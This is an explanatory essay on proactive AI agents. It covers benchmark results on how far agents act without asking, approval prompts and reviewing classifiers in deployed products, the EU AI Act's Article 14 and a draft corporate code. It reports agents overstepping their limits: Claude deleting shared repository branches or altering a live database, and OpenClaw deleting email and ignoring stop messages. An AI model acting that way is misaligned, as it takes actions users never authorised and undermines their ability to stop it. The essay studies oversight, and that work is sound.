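*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) argues that a proactive agent needs to do three things well. It should anticipate what the user needs and do the work correctly (task capability). It should do the work when computing resources are free and the results will be useful (temporal allocation). And it should keep the user's trust, partly by going only as far as the user wants, whether that means only preparing material, suggesting an action for approval, or acting without asking.

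The Proactivity-Gym benchmark has ten scenarios, each covering 7 to 10 simulated days. Each scenario has three versions of the user, who differ in how far they want the agent to go. The researchers tested 23 combinations of nine models and different supporting software. The best model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 65.1 out of 100 for task capability. It scheduled work correctly 51.7% of the time and matched how far the user wanted it to go 52.4% of the time. Every other model scored below 20% on scheduling and between 39% and 51% on how far to go. Choosing at random among the three options for how far to go would be right a third of the time.

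Scores for task capability and judgement about permission were only weakly correlated (0.34). More reasoning raised one GPT model's task capability from 50.0 to 58.9, while its trust scores levelled off. Waiting for more capable models may therefore not solve a company's permission problem.

The benchmark also had language models judge how much a user would trust each agent. The models' ratings followed task capability much more closely (0.70). They gave Opus 5 4.72 out of 5 for being understandable and 4.60 for competence, although it went too far or not far enough in nearly half of cases.

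To see how people would judge such behaviour, Oh and colleagues asked 30 students and professionals to read 14 scenarios. In one, a user taking a language class tells the agent always to get confirmation before adding review sessions to the calendar. On day 2 the agent asks first. On day 4 it adds a session and a reminder without asking, then tells the user. The session is useful and doesn't clash with anything.

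Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent went from respecting the user's wishes to ignoring them, and rose by only 1.27 when it went back to respecting them. The language-model judges had largely overlooked agents' failures to respect users' wishes, so a developer who relied on these judges could release an agent that people would soon stop trusting.

Trust may have fallen more because the agent disobeyed than because it took the initiative. The user had told the agent to ask, and repeated the instruction the day before the agent ignored it. People might be more forgiving of an agent that acted without asking if nobody had told it to ask. The participants were also reading about someone else's calendar, in a scenario that made the mistake easy to spot. A real user might not notice the extra session, or might be glad of it.

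Only 26.7% of the same participants would accept correct help that competed with what the user was doing, but 97.8% would accept work done overnight, even if it needed correcting in the morning. Even when immediate help would take only ten minutes to review and conflict with nothing, 64.4% preferred to have the work done overnight.

These answers are about imagined help, and correcting a bad draft may be more annoying in practice. But they suggest an arrangement that researchers had little reason to test in the older experiments, in which the agent starts work on its own initiative and the user decides when to look at the result and whether to use it. Someone has to steer an aircraft at every moment, so a machine can't take over the steering without affecting what the pilot is doing. An email agent can draft replies to the client overnight and leave them in a folder until the user is ready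 to look at them. If the agent guesses wrong about what the user wants, the user has an unwanted draft, but the client never sees it.

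## What deployed agents do, and what the rules require

In Proactivity-Gym, even the best model took the amount of initiative its user wanted only about half the time. Companies nonetheless sell proactive agents, and they combine the model's judgement with user settings, approval prompts and separate software that checks an action before the agent takes it.

Meta released a personal agent called Muse on 8 September 2026, and OpenAI released Dots three weeks later. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes them as agents "built to handle everything", whereas Auto GCAS has a single narrow goal. A dot or a Muse agent has its own computer in the cloud, works across the apps the user connects, and keeps working after the user closes the chat. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code mostly wait for a programmer to give them a task, but they choose many of the steps themselves.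 Both companies have published figures on how people supervise their coding agents.

### What the agents start

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it can do on its own. Within those limits, a dot can monitor ongoing work and suggest or complete the next steps, Keverenge (2026) reported at the launch in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. Users may not have to name a goal. Ortiz (2026), a reporter who had been sceptical of agents, writes in *Dots opens up* that a dot set up on a phone made impressive observations without any further input.

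OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from 2 December 2026, gives an example of how an agent and its user divide the work. Without being asked, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper and checks the shop's price-match policy. It starts a refund request, the first step that involves anyone else, only once the user approves.

Muse works in much the same way. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that once a person shares a goal, Muse helps make a plan and then advances the work on its own, which can include filling in forms and negotiating. It also makes unrequested suggestions, such as a grocery list based on a recipe video the person saved. Users can adjust how proactive it is, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*. LookOut offered a similar setting in 1999.

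Google launched CC as an experiment in December 2025. Each morning, CC emailed the user a summary of the day drawn from Gmail, Calendar and Drive, with draft replies and calendar links where they seemed useful. CC started on a schedule, and the user still had to send the drafts.

Users can also choose the trigger. Since 29 September 2026, ChatGPT has been able to start an automation when something changes in a connected app, for example by preparing a summary when new information arrives in a channel. This is the critical-event trigger from the older research, except that the user picks the event. A user who has ChatGPT draft a reply whenever a client asks to move a meeting has decided in advance that the work should start, without knowing which client or meeting it will be.

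A feature of Codex makes it harder to tell who started a task. In a test version from 9 October 2026, Codex suggests the programmer's next message. Pressing Tab puts the suggestion in the message box, where the programmer can edit it before sending. The programmer formally makes the request, but the idea may have come from the software, and a log of sent messages would not necessarily show the difference. If programmers accept these suggestions as readily as they approve prompts, a request will become weaker evidence that the user wanted the task done.

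Defaults also affect who starts things. OpenAI left Dots off by default for its Enterprise customers at launch, but by 2 December it described them as on by default. Someone presumably still has to set up a dot before it does anything, but employees are now offered one unless their employer objects.

### What needs approval, and who decides that

Muse checks with the person before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. Dots ask before sensitive actions too, and Ortiz reports that purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet need the user's approval. xAI, which makes a similar agent called Grok Bot, recommends explicit boundaries for a longer list of actions, including publishing, deleting data, changing permissions and accepting legal terms.

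Most of these actions reach other people or are hard to reverse, so by Horvitz's rule it makes sense to ask about them even when the agent is fairly confident. The agent reads mail and prepares drafts without asking, although reading confidential mail isn't harmless.

Deciding which actions are "sensitive" takes judgement, however, and the user often isn't the one who decides. Meta's Muse, OpenAI's dots and xAI's Grok Bot all use software to help decide when to leave a decision to the user. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Muse can suggest an action, but a separate agent called Sentinel determines whether to allow it, block it or send it to the user. Meta says that nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes a separate check before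 dots act. xAI's undated *Use Grok Bot* describes a check called Auto Review, which lets most actions run and shows the user the rest.

A separate checker has an advantage because it needn't share the agent's mistakes about what the user has authorised. Auto Review takes account of what users ask for in their own messages, but doesn't treat text from an email or a web page as a request, so a client who writes "please have your assistant clear Thursday afternoon" has not authorised anything. The checker can still miss what only the user knows, such as the dispute with this client. xAI partly addresses this with "Ask first" rules, which always produce a request for approval, regardless of Auto Review's assessment of the action.

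xAI also had to decide what happens when nobody answers. If the user is in a chat with Grok Bot, a request for approval waits. If the work started without the user, the request expires after about ten minutes, so silence presumably counts as a refusal, as it did with LookOut.

Standing permissions reduce the number of requests. Grok Bot offers "Allow once", "Always allow" and "Deny", and "Always allow" can save a rule for matching actions, but users may misunderstand which actions match. A user who presses it after a good reply to one client may think the rule covers only that client, while the software might apply it to every client. Users also see the button when they are looking at a single, probably harmless case and want to move on, which is a poor time to set a general rule. Meta lets people limit a permission to a particular task, service, transaction or period. A permission that expires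 can do less damage if the user misjudged it, but the agent will have to ask again later.

The activity view that OpenAI announced on 2 December lets users monitor, stop or redirect what their dots are doing in the background. Muse shows a record of everything it has done and plans to do, and users can change its access or disconnect an app at any time. The list of plans may be the most useful feature, because users who read it can object before Muse acts. None of these controls can recall a message already sent, and xAI warns that an approval "does not reverse work already completed".

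| Product | Starts without a request for that task | Needs approval | Standing permission | How the user stops it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dots (September to December 2026) | Monitoring, suggestions, next steps the user has allowed | Purchases and other sensitive actions | Custom Rules | Activity view |
| Muse (September 2026) | Suggestions, further work towards a goal | Sending email, purchases and other sensitive actions | Access by app, task, transaction or period | Changing access or disconnecting an app |
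| CC (December 2025) | Morning summary, drafts | User sends the drafts | – | – |
| Grok Bot (undated) | Routines and work set off by triggers | Anything Auto Review or an "Ask first" rule picks out | "Always allow" rules | "Deny", for actions that need approval |
| Codex, default mode (April 2026) | Steps within a task; later, suggested messages | Actions outside its sandbox | Exceptions in a settings file | Interrupting the session |

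(A dash means that there is nothing to compare.)

### How often people approve

Techlicious reports that Anthropic found people using Claude Code approved 93% of its permission prompts. Anthropic says this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Meta's executives told Axios that they had the same worry and therefore designed Muse to let previously authorised, lower-risk tasks proceed.

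Whether a 93% approval rate is a bad sign depends on how many of the prompts should have been approved. Suppose 7 in every 100 are for actions the user wouldn't want. A user who reads them all and refuses those seven approves 93%. A user who refuses seven prompts at random also approves 93%, but lets through about 6.5 of the seven bad actions on average. The 93% counts approvals of good and bad actions together, so it can't replace the invented 90% for the careless user in the earlier example.

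There is some reason to think that most prompts should be approved. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI supervises Codex. In its default mode, Codex can read files, edit within a set folder and run commands inside a sandbox, a part of the computer that the software walls off. Anything else needs the user's approval, and much of it is mundane. "Full Access" mode removes these limits. Auto-review, which OpenAI introduced in April 2026, keeps the sandbox but has a second agent judge the actions that would cross its boundary.

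An illustration from OpenAI's own use shows how few decisions reach a person under Auto-review:

| | Actions |
| --- | --- |
| All actions | 10,000 |
| Inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Sent to the reviewing agent | 720 |
| Approved by the reviewing agent | 713 |
| Rejected, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Rejected, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, Codex would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three. If the reviewing agent judged these actions correctly, a perfectly attentive user would have approved 99% of them, so a very high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean the user is careless. The 99% isn't comparable with Claude Code's 93%, because the two products require approval for different things.

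It also shows why staying attentive is hard. Someone answering all 720 prompts would see a bad one about once in every hundred, a tenth as often as participants saw failures in Lorenz's experiment.

The counts don't show how many of the 713 approvals were wrong. Anthropic has published an error estimate for the classifier that approves actions automatically in Claude Code. In *Claude Code Auto Mode* (March 2026), it tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user intended, and the classifier missed 17% of them. Anthropic's examples include tasks that users had started but in which Claude decided to delete branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, or to try to alter a live database.

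Fifty-two cases are too few for a precise rate, and nobody tested how many of the same cases busy users would miss, so it is unclear whether automatic review is safer than a person pressing "approve". Trębacz and colleagues make a more limited but stronger argument that frequent prompts frustrate people, and some respond by switching to Full Access, where nothing checks the action beforehand. A reviewer that catches most overreach is plainly better than no check at all.

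The best evidence on experience comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (February 2026), which analysed how people use Claude Code. New users let it run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. (A turn is the stretch of work between one message from the user and the next.)

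Anthropic interprets experienced users as moving from checking each action to watching the work and stepping in when needed, which amounts to moving from consent towards a veto. If they had stopped paying attention, they would probably interrupt less. The shift could reflect calibrated trust, because a programmer who has seen Claude run the same tests two hundred times learns little from approving the next run.

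Part of the increase may be mechanical, though. A user who has to approve each step can correct the agent at the prompt, but without prompts the user has to interrupt it to make the same correction. Experienced users may also attempt harder work, where more goes wrong. And people who find Claude Code unreliable probably give it up long before their 750th session, so those who remain may have trusted it more from the beginning. To tell trust from inattention, Anthropic would need to know whether users interrupted at the right moments and how much harm they missed. Comparing approvals of risky and harmless prompts would help, because attentive users should refuse many more of the risky ones.

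Claude also stops on its own to ask for clarification, and on the most complex tasks it did so more than twice as often as people interrupted it. The most common reason, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches, while 11% were requests for approval or confirmation. Like Morae's pauses, these stops help with choices that depend on the user's preferences, but they offer no protection when the agent doesn't realise there is anything to ask. In Anthropic's examples of overreach, Claude presumably thought it was doing what the user wanted.

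### An instruction to wait

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, wrote on X that an agent had deleted email from Yue's inbox without permission. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. Yue had told it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until Yue agreed.

The arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was much larger. Language models can take in only a limited amount of text, and when a conversation gets too long, programs like OpenClaw replace the earlier part with a summary, which is known as compaction. According to Yue, the instruction to wait disappeared at that point, and the agent began deleting. Yue sent it messages from a phone telling it to stop, but it carried on, and Yue had to run to the computer to shut it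 down. (Axios later wrote that the agent had deleted files from Yue's Mac, but Yue's own posts were about email.)

This explanation comes from Yue, and one case can't show how often this happens. But it clearly illustrates a failure that more careful wording wouldn't have prevented. The instruction existed only as text that the model was meant to take into account. The software let the agent delete mail throughout, so once the text was gone, nothing prevented it from doing so. If Yue had given OpenClaw permission only to read mail, it couldn't have deleted anything, even after losing the instruction.

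The attempts to stop the agent failed for a related reason. The agent may or may not act on a message saying "stop", as with any other text it receives. A stop button that ends the program works without the agent's cooperation, but the user has to be able to reach it, and Yue's was on a computer in another place.

Weeks of good behaviour on the test inbox may have made this worse. They were evidence that the agent followed instructions in short conversations, and Yue reasonably assumed it would do the same with the real inbox, which Yue later called a rookie mistake. People who don't study AI for a living are even less likely to know that a larger inbox could make the agent lose an instruction.

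A limit that the software enforces is therefore safer than a request, but it has to match what the user wants to allow. An agent with permission to delete newsletters might be able to delete every other email too, if the mail program offers only one permission for deleting. The limit also has to cover every route to the same action. If a user refuses an agent access to an email app but leaves it a web browser that is signed in to the same account, the agent can still act on the account through the website. Sentinel checks whatever Muse tries to send to the internet, which covers more of these routes than a setting on a single app would.

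Enforcement also can't prevent mistakes in actions an agent is permitted to take. An agent with permission to email clients can still offer four o'clock to the wrong one. Some of what companies describe as enforcement also relies on a model's judgement. Auto-review and Anthropic's classifier read a proposed action and decide whether it is acceptable, and the classifier missed about one in six overreaches. These checks are stronger than an instruction to the agent but less reliable than a fixed block. For an action as hard to undo as emptying an inbox, it is better to have a fixed rule that the agent must always ask the user, even if some of the questions are needless.

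### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The main legal rule on human control of AI in Europe is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024. It applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Some are products that already need approval under other EU laws, such as medical devices and machinery, or safety components of such products. Others are for particular uses, including hiring, marking exams, judging creditworthiness, running critical infrastructure and controlling borders.

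Moving a client's call is not on that list, so most of what a personal email agent does falls outside Article 14. The same agent could fall under Article 14 if an employer used it to rank job applications. A company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use can also take on the provider's duties under the Act.

These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus delayed them until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

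Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to suit the risks, the context and how autonomous the system is. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it isn't working properly
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
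- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Nearly all of Article 14 concerns people's ability to understand, refuse and stop an AI system. A person may decide not to use the system in a particular situation, which gives them some say over whether it starts work. But the article doesn't generally require the system to wait for a request or get consent before each action. A hiring system that ranks applications as soon as they arrive could comply, provided someone can oversee it, reject its rankings and stop it.

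The Act makes one exception, requiring consent from two people, for systems that identify people at a distance from their faces or other physical features. The organisation using such a system may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, although the Act allows some exemptions for police and border authorities. Separate checks matter because a second officer who looks at the same screen after the first may add as little as Olson's second pilots did.

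The requirement to stay aware of over-reliance is probably the weakest on the list. Pilots know that automation makes mistakes, but those in Olson and Sarter's study still approved proposals they should have refused. The word "effectively" may be more useful, because a regulator could ask a provider to show that the people overseeing a system catch its errors, for example by planting some. A button that nobody presses in time would then count against the provider.

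### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Under the draft, Microsoft's models must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

An agent that has to clear an inbox by the end of the day, and can't get an answer from its user, has a reason to treat the missing approval as an obstacle. The draft code puts control above completion, so the agent should leave the inbox as it is and report that it failed. Users would have to accept more unfinished work, and a company that judged its agents only by how many tasks they completed would reward them for breaking the code.

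The models had not yet been trained on the draft when Microsoft published it, and the company intended a revised version to guide development from 2027. Even then, the code will influence what a model tends to do without making any action impossible. A model trained to put human control first could still lose an instruction in the way Yue described, and would then be unable to follow it. The code would be much more effective if the software also enforced permissions.

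Like Article 14, the code has much more on stopping an agent than on starting one. A Microsoft agent that began rearranging a calendar unasked, within its permissions, and stopped as soon as the user objected would meet the requirements on shutdown and on working around rules. The code leaves the question of whether the agent should have started to product settings, which in practice means to the company that chooses the defaults and the user who may or may not change them.

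There is a case for not requiring a request before an agent starts. Starting covers everything from reading a message to paying a bill, and a blanket requirement would forbid automatic braking and the overnight drafts that people in Oh's study overwhelmingly welcomed. It makes more sense to regulate actions by what they could do. But a right to stop an agent is useful only to someone who knows it is running. Users know this when they requested the task. When an agent starts by itself at three in the morning, the user can't stop it until something alerts them, and by then it may already have emailed a client.
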